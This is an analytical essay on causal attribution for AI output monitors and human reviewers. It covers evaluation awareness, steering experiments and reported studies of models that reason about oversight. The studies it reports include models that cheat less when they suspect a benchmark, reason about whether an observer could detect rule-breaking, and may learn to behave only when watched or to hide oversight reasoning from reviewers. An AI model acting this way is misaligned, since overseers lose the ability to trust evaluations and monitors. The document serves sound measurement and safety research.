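The formal definitions have trouble with a simpler case, called bogus prevention. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe an assassin who decides at the last moment not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in it, and the victim survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival, because there was no poison. The equation for a monitor and a harmless draft has the same form:

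No harm = No threat or Guard present

This equation also describes two components when approval from either is enough for a refund. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, stresses that any definition based only on the equations must treat the two cases alike. The guard and the absence of a threat are therefore each a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions and jointly a cause under the 2015 definition, so the guard is at least part of a cause under all three, even though there was no threat.

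### Defaults and normality

Halpern and Hitchcock's main remedy is to also rank situations by how normal they are. "Normal" can mean common, permitted by a rule, or consistent with how something is supposed to work. A dependence counts only if the situation that reveals it is at least as normal as what actually happened. In the bodyguard's case, the actual situation contains an antidote and no poison, while the revealing situation contains poison and no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock treat adding either substance as unusual. Each situation then has one unusual feature that the other lacks, so they cannot be ranked against each other, and the bodyguard is not a cause. The assassin's restraint is no longer a cause either, because the same situation would be needed to reveal that the outcome depends on it.

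The situation that would reveal an AI monitor's effect is always one with a harmful draft and no monitor, so the result depends on whether harmful drafts and monitors are normal in that system.

| Harmful drafts | Having a monitor | Revealing situation compared with the actual one | Does the monitor count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Usual | Less normal | No |
| Unusual | Unusual | Cannot be ranked | No |
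| Usual | Usual | Cannot be ranked | No |
| Usual | Unusual | More normal | Yes |

The last row could describe the first week of a trial monitor on a public chatbot that attackers target constantly. A customer asks about opening hours, and the monitor passes the harmless answer. Under the 2005 definition with this ranking, the monitor is a cause of the absence of harm. Attacks by other people are a poor reason to call it a cause. Halpern raises a similar doubt when he asks whether we would judge the bodyguard differently in a world where poisoning was common.

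In *Normal Causes for Normal Effects*, Harinen argues that Halpern and Hitchcock's way of excluding bogus prevention is open to counterexamples. He sketches an alternative based on the observation that people usually focus on abnormal effects as well as abnormal causes. That would fit the chatbot, since no one looks for what prevented harm when a chatbot gives a harmless answer about opening hours.

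McDonald also objects more generally that norms can conflict, and that a complete theory would have to explain how to weigh them. If office rules or social conventions help to determine causes, causation is no longer independent of what people think. She also cites an argument by Blanchard and Schaffer that the approach is psychologically implausible. *Graded Causation and Defaults* accepts the dependence on norms but confines it to verdicts about particular causes. The equations remain objective, and anyone who proposes a ranking has to defend it. In a dispute between suppliers, each side can still argue for the ranking that suits it.

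### Recording whether the guard acted

The other remedy is to add a variable for whether the guard actually stopped anything:

Guard acts = Threat and Guard present

No harm = No threat or Guard acts

The guard did not act because there was no threat. If an investigator holds the guard's inaction fixed and supposes that there was a threat, harm follows, so the absence of a threat is an actual cause by itself under the 2015 definition. The guard is no longer even part of a cause, because adding it to the absence of a threat would violate minimality and removing the guard alone changes nothing. Halpern shows that including the variable also rules out the guard as a cause under the earlier definitions, and he considers this arguably the better solution.

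| Definition | Without the added variable | With the added variable |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither | neither |
| 2001 and 2005 definitions | no threat and the guard, each | no threat |
| 2015 definition | no threat and the guard, jointly | no threat |

McDonald justifies the extra variable independently of the desired answer, and argues that a model should show the intermediate events through which one thing partly affects another. An antidote saves someone by neutralising poison, and a monitor prevents harm by blocking a draft. In most software, the block is also a real signal that an engineer can force on or off, so it passes the test for proposed variables described earlier. The refund assistant's model already includes the block as V.

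Halpern does not think added variables make normality unnecessary. People's causal judgments seem to depend on normality, and nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace it. For a silent monitor, though, adding a variable that records the block is simpler and leaves less to argue about.

### Four kinds of silent monitor

A monitor may not intervene because there is nothing harmful to block. In that case, it did not cause the absence of harm on that request. But the lack of intervention is not evidence that the monitor works, because a crashed monitor can leave the same record as one that would have blocked a harmful draft. To check that it works, the shop has to submit a known harmful draft in a test environment and see whether the monitor blocks it.

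Other monitors have to pass a draft before it can go out. The refund assistant's equations do not specify what happens if V returns no result at all, so suppose the shop sends a draft only after an explicit pass, and discards blocked drafts instead of sending them to H. Whether the pass caused the release depends on what the investigator puts in its place:

| Instead of the pass | Does the draft go out? | Was the pass a cause of the release? |
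|---|---|---|
| The monitor blocks the draft | No | Yes |
| The monitor crashes and the shop still requires a pass | No | Yes |
| The shop runs the system with no monitor and no required pass | Yes | No |

"The monitor is absent" could describe either of the last two rows, so a report should specify which one it means. Explaining how a harmful message got through requires comparing the monitor's pass with a block, while deciding whether to keep the monitor requires comparing the system with one that never had it. If the draft was harmless, the monitor was not a cause of the absence of harm in any of the three rows, although its pass was a cause of the release in two.

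In the original assistant, a blocked draft goes to H. If H would have approved it, a block would only have delayed the refund, so V's pass fails the but-for test. The pass is still an actual cause of the refund, because the investigator can hold H at "none", as in the actual run, and a block would then have prevented the refund.

Placing a second safeguard behind the monitor creates another pattern, called preemptive prevention. In the standard example, a catcher stops a ball on its way to a window, but a wall stands between the catcher and the window, so the window would have survived without the catch. If we remove the catch but hold fixed the fact that the wall did not stop the ball, the window breaks. By Halpern's definition, the catch is therefore a cause of the window's survival and the wall is not. When one monitor blocks a harmful draft before it reaches a second monitor, the first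 corresponds to the catcher and the second, which never intervened, corresponds to the wall.

Many people hesitate to credit the catcher. One possible explanation is that doing so requires imagining that a solid wall fails to stop a ball, which would be very abnormal. If the second obstacle were another catcher, we would only have to imagine a dropped ball. AI monitors are usually more like catchers than walls because they do miss things, so credit for a block is easier to defend.

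The remaining kind is a monitor that should have blocked a draft and did not. The investigator has to insert the missing block and see whether the harm disappears. Removing the monitor is the wrong test, because the harm would have occurred without it too. If two monitors both passed the draft and either could have stopped it, each failure is a but-for cause, since one block would have been enough. The case is like Sartorio's phone lines if V scored a harmful draft too low and the connection that carries its blocks was also broken, since a correct score would have changed nothing. Under the 2015 definition, the low score and the broken connection are a joint cause, and the shop has to repair both.

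Inserting a block shows what it would have achieved, but not whether the monitor was supposed to block the output. *Graded Causation and Defaults* illustrates the problem with flowers that die in hot weather while their owner is away. They would have lived if any one of the neighbours had watered them. Some philosophers deny that omissions are ever causes, some count all omissions as causes, and some count only the omissions of people who were supposed to act.

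Norms also affect how people compare causes. In one experiment, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Only assistants are allowed to take pens. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the study, participants rated their agreement that the professor caused the problem at 4.05 out of 7, against 2.51 for the assistant. When both were allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant's conduct and permission had not changed.

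Hitchcock and Knobe defend this habit in *Cause and Norm* (2009). They argue that singling out causes helps people find suitable places to intervene, and that making the professor follow the rule is a better remedy than stopping the assistant. The habit is useful when choosing which monitor to repair, but risky in an investigation, because a change in one component's duties could alter the apparent causal role of another. The investigator should report separately whether a block would have prevented the harm and whether the monitor had a duty to block.

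The second finding is more complicated if the monitor was known to be unreliable. Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether a neighbour known to be unreliable would be less of a cause, since nobody expected him to water the flowers. They guessed that he would be no less culpable, but that people would shift some causal responsibility to the owner for choosing him. Similarly, a supplier should not avoid a finding just because its monitor often fails, and a shop that knew about the failures must explain why it chose that monitor.

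### One output and many

A monitor that rarely intervenes can still make a system much safer. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is harmful, and V blocks every harmful draft and no others. Removing V would change nothing on the other 999 drafts, so V is not a cause of their being harmless. Over a million drafts, however, V prevents 1,000 harmful outputs. If the drafts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output in 1,000 drafts without V would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

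Real monitors make mistakes, so the number of blocks is a poor measure of the harm prevented. The following figures, also invented, describe a million drafts and a monitor with the same rate of blocking:

| Draft | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Harmless | 200 | 998,900 | 999,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

If blocked drafts never go out, the monitor reduces harmful outputs from 900 to 100. Its average effect is 800 in a million, or 0.0008 per draft, which is the same kind of quantity as Birnbaum importance. The monitor made no difference to safety on the 998,900 harmless drafts it passed. Its failure to block the 100 harmful drafts it passed was a cause of harm if it was supposed to block them and a block would have worked. The average cannot show which case a particular unblocked draft falls into.

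Judging whether the monitor caused particular outputs also doesn't show how many harmful outputs it prevents overall. Suppose a second monitor checks every draft the first one passes, and catches half of the harmful ones regardless of which drafts they are. Removing the first monitor would then raise harmful outputs from 50 to 450, so it prevents 400. If the second monitor is instead an exact copy of the first, it would catch the same 800 drafts and miss the same 100. Removing the first would then leave harmful outputs at 100, even though it was the actual cause of safety in all 800 cases where it blocked a harmful draft.

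A monitor may also contribute to the threats it stops. *Graded Causation and Defaults* describes two bodyguards who want to appear heroic. One puts an antidote in a drink, and only then does the other add poison. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, but without the antidote there would have been no poison. Similarly, a shop might let M approve large refunds only because a monitor is in place. Without the monitor, some of the harmful drafts it blocks would then not exist. To find the monitor's net effect, the shop should compare the present system with the one it would actually run without the monitor, which would have a lower refund limit.

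A long record without any blocks limits how much harm a monitor can be preventing by blocking, as long as future drafts resemble past ones. If the monitor has passed 10,000 independent drafts and blocked none, the shop can be 95% confident that its blocking rate on such drafts is below about 3 in 10,000. But an attacker could make future drafts quite different, and even a monitor that very rarely blocks may be worth running if a single harmful output would be disastrous.

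### A decision procedure

1. Declare the outcome. "This draft went out", "no harm occurred" and "harmful outputs are rare" need different tests.
2. If the outcome is a rate, compare many runs of the present system with many runs of the system the shop would use without the monitor. Let other safeguards respond, and check a sample of both blocked and passed drafts.
3. If the outcome is the release of one draft, state what replaces the monitor's pass: a block, a crash, or a system built without the monitor. The pass was a but-for cause, relative to that replacement, if the draft would not have gone out.
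4. If the outcome is that one request caused no harm, find out whether the draft was harmful, using evidence other than the monitor's own score. If it was harmless, the monitor was not a cause of the safe result by blocking.
5. If the draft was harmful and a safeguard blocked it, use the log to identify which one. Hold the safeguards behind it at their actual inaction and remove the block. If harm follows, the block was a cause, and the silent safeguards behind it were not.
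6. If a harmful draft went out and caused harm, insert the missing block and let everything after it respond. If the harm disappears, the monitor's silence was a cause. If it remains, look for a broken connection or another failure that was also enough to let the draft through. Record separately whether the monitor had a duty to block.
7. If the model could have known about the monitor, do not report that the monitor had no effect until a separate test has compared the model's drafts with and without that knowledge.

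## Testing whether a model acts differently because it is monitored

A monitor can change an output without blocking anything. The model may write a safer draft because it predicts that someone will check its work. Or developers may have used a monitor's reports in training, so that the model behaves differently even when no monitor is running. Frankfurt's intervener, Black, has neither kind of influence, because Jones doesn't know about him and Black didn't help form Jones's character.

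Suppose the refund assistant's instructions mention its monitor, V. If the shop switches V off for one run, the instructions still mention it, and the model M still has the weights that training gave it. M writes the same draft, the same refund goes out, and V looks idle. To represent the missing influences, the causal model needs two more variables:

Draft = f(request, B, T)

B is whether M treats the request as monitored, and T is whether M's training used the monitor's signal. "Belief" here means only an internal state that responds to signs of monitoring and can affect the draft. Switching V off today does not change B or T.

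*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a version of the company's o3 model reasoning in this way. The model had instructions not to use code for its intermediate calculations, though nothing blocked it from doing so. It considered whether anyone could find out, concluded that an observer would see the code run, and decided to obey. The transcript doesn't prove that the model would have used code if it had thought it was unobserved. An experiment is needed to find that out.

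### A two-by-two test

To separate blocking from belief, the shop can run the same 10,000 requests through four versions of the assistant. V is either on or off, and M's instructions say either that V is checking every draft or that no monitor is running. In these invented figures, V blocks 80% of wrong approvals, and blocked drafts never lead to a payment:

| What M is told | What V does | Wrong approvals drafted | Wrong refunds paid |
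|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor off | Off | 100 | 100 |
| Monitor off | On | 100 | 20 |
| Monitor on | Off | 40 | 40 |
| Monitor on | On | 40 | 8 |

M's belief that it is monitored prevents 60 wrong refunds on its own, and V's blocking prevents 80 on its own. Together they prevent 92 rather than 140, because V would have blocked 48 of the 60 wrong approvals that M no longer writes. This overlap, 8 − 20 − 40 + 100 = 48, is the same interaction term that separates noising from denoising in a neural network.

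A shop that tells M about V and then switches V off without telling M is comparing the last two rows. It would conclude that V prevents 32 wrong refunds. But if it removed V and corrected M's instructions, wrong refunds would rise by 92. In the extreme case, telling M to expect a check prevents every wrong approval, so V never blocks anything and switching it off for a day has no effect.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken measured the combined effect in people with a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned before construction that government auditors would definitely examine their project, whereas the usual chance was about 4%. Olken compared the official accounts with independent engineers' estimates of what each road had actually cost. The announced audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.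 They also led to more jobs for relatives of the project's officials, so the officials may have shifted some of their self-dealing to forms that auditors were less likely to object to.

Olken's comparison is roughly between the first and last rows of the table, since the villages that expected an audit also received one. Expecting an audit probably explains much of the effect, because an audit cannot easily recover money that is already gone. But no group of villages expected an audit that never came, as the third row would require.

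Unlike Olken, the shop can run all four versions on identical requests, but it still has to word them carefully. A notice that V looks for refunds on orders more than 30 days old also reminds M of the 30-day rule, so the shop needs another version that states the rule without mentioning a monitor. A statement that nobody is watching may sound like a trap, which is a reason to add a version that says nothing about monitoring. Two of the four versions tell M something false, and the test works only if M accepts it.

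Wrong approvals are rare, so the samples must be large. With 10,000 requests in each version, the 95% intervals for 100 and 40 wrong approvals are about 82 to 121 and 29 to 54, so the effect of belief is clear. With 200 requests in each, the shop would expect two wrong approvals in one version and fewer than one in the other. If M works in many steps, a blocked step is evidence to M that a monitor exists, regardless of its instructions. The effect of the notice is then easiest to isolate in what M does before the first block.

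### How often models recognise a test

Most of the published evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Expecting to be tested differs from expecting to be monitored. A model may think that it is serving a real customer in a conversation that someone will review, or that it is in a test whose results nobody will read. But a model that expects either one may act on a guess about who will judge its output.

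Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading its stated reasoning or examining its internal activations. Anthropic examines activations when it audits its Claude models. An AI investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that Claude internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the scores for four recent models. Apollo Research, a safety lab, counted how often OpenAI's models said they were in an alignment test, and the news site Forkast reported the results.

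| Model | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Samples that mention an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples that mention an alignment test | 16% |

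The two 43% figures measure different things in different scenarios, so they don't show that the two models are equally aware. The fall from 43% to 16% also doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol recognises fewer tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5, but that other analysis suggested it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz predicts that future Opus models will get better at telling tests from real use but mention it less. Anthropic found significantly more mentions of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5, which belongs to a different line of models, than in earlier models.

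The internal measure has a different weakness, which is that nobody has tested its causal claim by changing the model's awareness to see whether its choice changes. By definition, the measure requires that awareness affected a choice, but the judge decides this by reading. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

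It isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it thinks it is being monitored. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates the model's activations into short texts. In one audit, the model spent many simulated months talking to a lonely user and behaved well, repeatedly steering the person back towards friends and a therapist. Neither side mentioned a test, but the tool's output described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". In other transcripts, the output suggested that the model thought someone was testing whether it would refuse a harmful request, and it complied anyway. These cases came mostly from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the activations came from an early version of the model. The cases show that awareness of a test can accompany good or bad conduct, but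 not how often it accompanies either.

Some apparent awareness of being tested may be recognition of a familiar format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested whether open models could tell test transcripts from real ones. When it moved the content into a different format, the best AUC was only 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. A neutral rewording of another set of questions, which ask models about their own situation, broke the performance of 13 out of 36 models. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 57.5% correct to 33.8%. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, still separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of at least 0.98, which is almost perfect, so the activations still contained information that the model's answers no longer reflected.

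Explicit reasoning of this kind seems to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about oversight or scoring that lies outside the story of the task. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between OpenAI staff and Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies to the public. A shop should therefore be cautious about applying results from artificial tests to its own customers' requests. Counting mentions in the reasoning gives only a lower limit, though, and these rates may not hold for a shop whose instructions already tell the model about a monitor.

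### Changing the belief

The easiest way to change what a model expects is to tell it what to expect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one sentence in one environment. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

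In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, raising the rate when the stated purpose was correct and lowering it when it was incorrect. All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified an evaluation's purpose.

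The two results may be compatible. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's conduct announced a test and also hinted at its purpose by saying that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour". An experiment on a monitor faces the same ambiguity. If M drafts fewer wrong approvals after reading that V checks the age of each order, it may be responding to the prospect of a check or to learning what the shop cares about. The version that states the rule without mentioning the monitor would distinguish these explanations.

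Steering changes the internal state directly and leaves the words alone. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Collect pairs of inputs that differ in whether they look like a test or like real use.
2. Record the model's activations on both and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. Run the model on new inputs, adding some multiple of that direction to strengthen the representation or subtracting it to suppress it.
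4. Compare the behaviour with that of the unsteered model.
5. Repeat with random directions of the same size.

Steering tests use random directions as controls because any large enough push can disturb a network. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering an 8-billion-parameter model at several layers lowered its AUC for telling tests from real use by 0.123 and moved its rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points either way, while the random controls had no effect. Whether steering had an effect also depended on its strength, so a null result at one strength is weak evidence that the representation plays no part in the model's behavior.

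Results on larger models agree, though the published summaries give less detail. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) says that removing models' awareness of a test makes them do more covert harm, and adding it makes them do less. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which works with OpenAI on such tests. In Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic steered against a related representation, awareness of a grader, and found that this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. A change in communication is not necessarily a change in safety, which is a good reason to specify the outcome being tested in advance.

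If steering with the direction for being tested changes the behaviour and steering with random directions does not, the representation contributes to the behaviour. But the direction may represent more than the belief in being tested, because inputs that look like tests also tend to be more artificial, more dramatic and more likely to involve harm. A model that complies more often after the direction is suppressed may have stopped suspecting a test, or may have become less suspicious of the user. Random directions can't rule out the second explanation, because they don't represent anything in particular. A stricter control would steer at the same strength with directions for related ideas, such as fiction or danger. Steering also shares the more general faults of ablation and other interventions on activations.

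A direction derived from tests would also be wrong for the refund assistant. The shop could derive a better one from its two notices, which differ only in whether V is on. It could then add that direction while the instructions say that no monitor is running. If wrong approvals fell from 100 towards 40, the representation of being monitored would explain at least part of the effect of belief.

Another approach is to avoid making the model suspicious. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, replays de-identified conversations from a recent deployment with a new model, which makes the test look much more like real use. This gives a better estimate of how the model will behave under its normal expectations. But because the method doesn't vary those expectations, it cannot show how much they affect the model's behavior.

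### Effects that come through training

A monitor can influence training if developers penalise the outputs it flags, remove them from the training data, or repair the tasks that produced them. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives an example of repairing tasks. Some computer-use training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for trying to guess one. Anthropic discovered this by monitoring the training run. In a later evaluation, every production Claude model tried to find or guess credentials in 100% of such tasks, so the monitoring had not stopped the behaviour. But Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks, found that about half either encouraged cheating or made it possible, and removed those from future training until it could improve them. If the next model guesses fewer passwords, the earlier monitor will be one of the causes, even if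 nobody runs it again.

To measure an effect of this kind, developers need two models that differ only in the monitor's signal. They can start from the same checkpoint and train two copies on the same tasks in the same order, one with V's reports and one without, and repeat this with several random seeds because training runs vary. Then they test both copies with V switched off. They also need to vary what each copy is told, because training with a monitor can teach a model to follow the rule or to follow it when watched. These invented figures show wrong approvals per 10,000 requests:

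| Copy of M | Told monitor off | Told monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without V's signal | 100 | 40 |
| Trained with V's signal, if it learned the rule | 20 | 15 |
| Trained with V's signal, if it learned to behave when watched | 95 | 5 |

If the shop tested the copies only with the notice that V is on, the last copy would look best, even though it is nearly as bad as the untrained one when nothing indicates that it is being checked.

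The closest published studies follow one model through training rather than make this comparison. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked o3 through reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities, before any safety training. Explicit mentions of an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in alignment evaluations, although the model had not trained on tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in a scenario where reasoning length stayed about the same. So a model can learn to think about who is judging it just from being scored, without a safety monitor.

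Anthropic found that awareness of a grader increased during Mythos 5's training but stayed roughly constant during Mythos 5.1's, where it was already present in most of the long coding tasks at the start. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared successive training stages of Olmo, an open model. An internal representation of being tested existed before any fine-tuning, grew while the model learned from example answers, and then levelled off. The effect of steering, however, kept growing at every stage. Later training apparently did more to connect the representation to the model's behavior than to create it.

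What happened to o3 between the end of its capability training and its release is harder to interpret. It had alignment training in that period, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the two versions in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
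| A quiz where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log entries that the model is under pressure to falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or learned not to mention the oversight it was still taking into account. They also describe how monitoring could make this problem worse over time. When a monitor catches misbehaviour in real use, developers turn the case into a new evaluation and improve the model until it passes, which may favour models that are good at guessing what the evaluators want.

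The same concern applies when the shop scores its two copies of M. A copy trained on V's reports may have learned which wrong approvals V misses, much as the Indonesian officials seem to have shifted towards hiring relatives. V would then give that copy's drafts low risk scores whether or not they were correct. The shop should instead count wrong approvals using its own order records, which were not used in training.

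## Measuring what a human overseer contributes

Suppose the shop starts sending every draft to its human reviewer, H, who sees M's recommendation and either confirms or reverses it. Over 10,000 requests she reverses 100 recommendations, an override rate of 1%. The shop wants to know whether she makes the decisions more accurate. It can't rerun H the way it reruns a model, because she remembers cases, gets tired and may work more carefully when she knows she's being tested.

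### What a low override rate can mean

M may be right about almost every request, which leaves H little to correct. H may be deferring to M without checking (automation bias). Or she may suspect mistakes but lack the time to investigate or the power to object.

An engineer can check part of this from the system's design. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, count a question to a human as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs. This is a but-for test of the reviewer's role, and the engineer can run it by entering both answers on the same case. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a reviewer may be given an important question even though the software doesn't use her answer. Their definition excludes the power to stop a system, and they call it "trivial monitoring" when a person has no other power. They acknowledge that stopping a system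 can be crucial for safety, and stopping wrong refunds is much of what the shop wants from H.

A reviewer may also have the power to override but be afraid to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career, even where the employer measures how many cases each reviewer gets through.

Three experiments help to separate the explanations:

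1. Ask H to decide a random sample of cases before she sees M's recommendation, then show it to her and let her change her mind. If her first answers are usually right and match M's, there was little to override. If she often abandons a right answer for M's wrong one, she is deferring.
2. Plant known errors among the ordinary drafts, and intercept any payment that results. Give H extra time on some of them, and ask her in confidence which drafts she thought were wrong. If she catches more errors with extra time, she was short of time. If she noticed errors but let them through, she may not feel able to object.
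3. Send some requests to H and others straight to the customer, at random, and compare the number of wrong decisions.

The first experiment may overstate H's usual contribution, because deciding for herself makes her study the case. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and planting them too often may make H look harder. The sample also has to be large enough, since even if she catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for her success rate is 79% to 96%.

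Only the third experiment measures the net effect of review, including any mistakes that H adds. Suppose M gets 200 of the 10,000 requests wrong, and 60 of H's 100 reversals correct a mistake while 40 create one. Wrong decisions then fall from 200 to 180. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 between two groups of 10,000, so the experiment would probably miss the improvement. Checking the 100 reversals against the order records takes less work, since the log already shows what M would have done. Random assignment is still necessary if review has other effects, such as delays that lead customers to withdraw their requests.

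### Experiments on review

Published experiments give little reason to assume that adding a human improves an AI system's decisions. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI agents for business use, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination could still have beaten the worse of the two, so the result doesn't show that review is useless. But a shop with an accurate model should check whether H's corrections outnumber her mistakes.

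Some evidence suggests that human overseers defer to the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because participants anchored on the number. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. That study resembles the test with planted errors and shows that expertise does not prevent deference.

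AI can also make reviewers better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a creditor has met the requirements for winning a case by default. In paired comparisons, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and cut review time by 24% to 34%. Reviewers improved at both correctly rejecting and correctly accepting cases, so they had not simply become stricter. But the study compared people with and without the assistant, so it measured the AI's contribution. It would need a third arm, in which the AI decided alone, to measure what the human adds.

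Randomised evidence from real decisions is scarce. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, identifies only one field trial that randomised AI risk assessments for judges, and calls it the first. Other researchers have studied courts that assign cases to judges at random. Each judge in these courts receives a similar mix of cases, so differences in how often judges override a score can't be due to some of them getting harder cases.

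### The ResQu measure

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a single number for the human's contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how uncertain the outcome remains once we know everything the automated system did:

Human responsibility = entropy(Z given Y) / entropy(Z)

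Z is the outcome, and Y stands for the system's variables: the data it acquired, its analysis and its recommendation. Entropy measures uncertainty:

Entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible outcome. It is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. The score is 0 if the system's variables completely determine the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of them.

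For example, suppose M approves 70% of requests and H never overrides it. Anyone who knows M's recommendation then knows the outcome, so H scores 0. Now suppose that H reverses 5% of the recommendations at random. Given M's recommendation, the outcome is 95% certain, and the remaining entropy is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.286

The shop now approves 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of requests, and the entropy of a 68% chance is 0.904. H's score is 0.286/0.904 = 0.32, although her overrides are pure noise. The table gives the scores for other reviewers of the same system, if Y includes only M's recommendation:

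| What the reviewer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Confirms every recommendation without looking | 0 |
| Checks every case carefully and always agrees | 0 |
| Reverses 1% at random | 0.09 |
| Reverses 5% at random | 0.32 |
| Reverses 5% of approvals and 5% of refusals, all of them mistakes | 0.32 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 |
| Ignores the recommendation and tosses a coin | 1 |

The score therefore cannot distinguish corrections from noise, or careful agreement from deference, so an employer who rewarded high scores would encourage arbitrary overrides. The reviewer who reverses everything scores 0 even though she changes every output, because her decisions are perfectly predictable from M's. A low score means that the human adds little variation of her own, not that she makes no difference.

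Douer and Meyer intended the measure mainly for designers. They argue that the degree of responsibility has limited value to designers because it applies to one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over future events. To predict the score of an unbuilt system, they assume a rational human who knows how accurate the automation is and has information uncorrelated with the automation's. That last assumption would fail in the shop, where H and M read the same order record. Even calculating the score from actual decisions requires both the human and the system to behave consistently over time, which learning or fatigue could prevent.

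Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model's predictions in two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of systems of differing accuracy. The predicted responsibility scores correlated strongly with the participants' measured scores and with their own ratings of their responsibility. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on its advice less than they should have, so their measured scores were higher than the model predicted.

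### Measures for a single decision

An investigator who has only one event cannot calculate entropy from it. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two other measures for decisions in which the human had the final word. The first measures how much of the information came from the human:

Human share of the information = D(all, system) / [D(all, system) + D(all, human)]

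"All" is the set of probabilities that a rational person would assign from all the available information. "System" is the set based on only the system's information, and "human" is the set based on only the human's. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the system's information alone would have led to the same conclusion, the human's share is 0.

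The second measure is how reasonable the decision was:

Reasonableness = e^(expected value of the action taken) / e^(expected value of the best action)

In Douer and Meyer's example, an alarm system has to detect a signal that is present 20% of the time. The alarm goes off, which by itself implies a 72% chance of a signal. The human's own reading by itself implies a 1% chance. Together they imply 8%, which is much closer to the human's figure than to the system's, and the human's share of the information is 79%.

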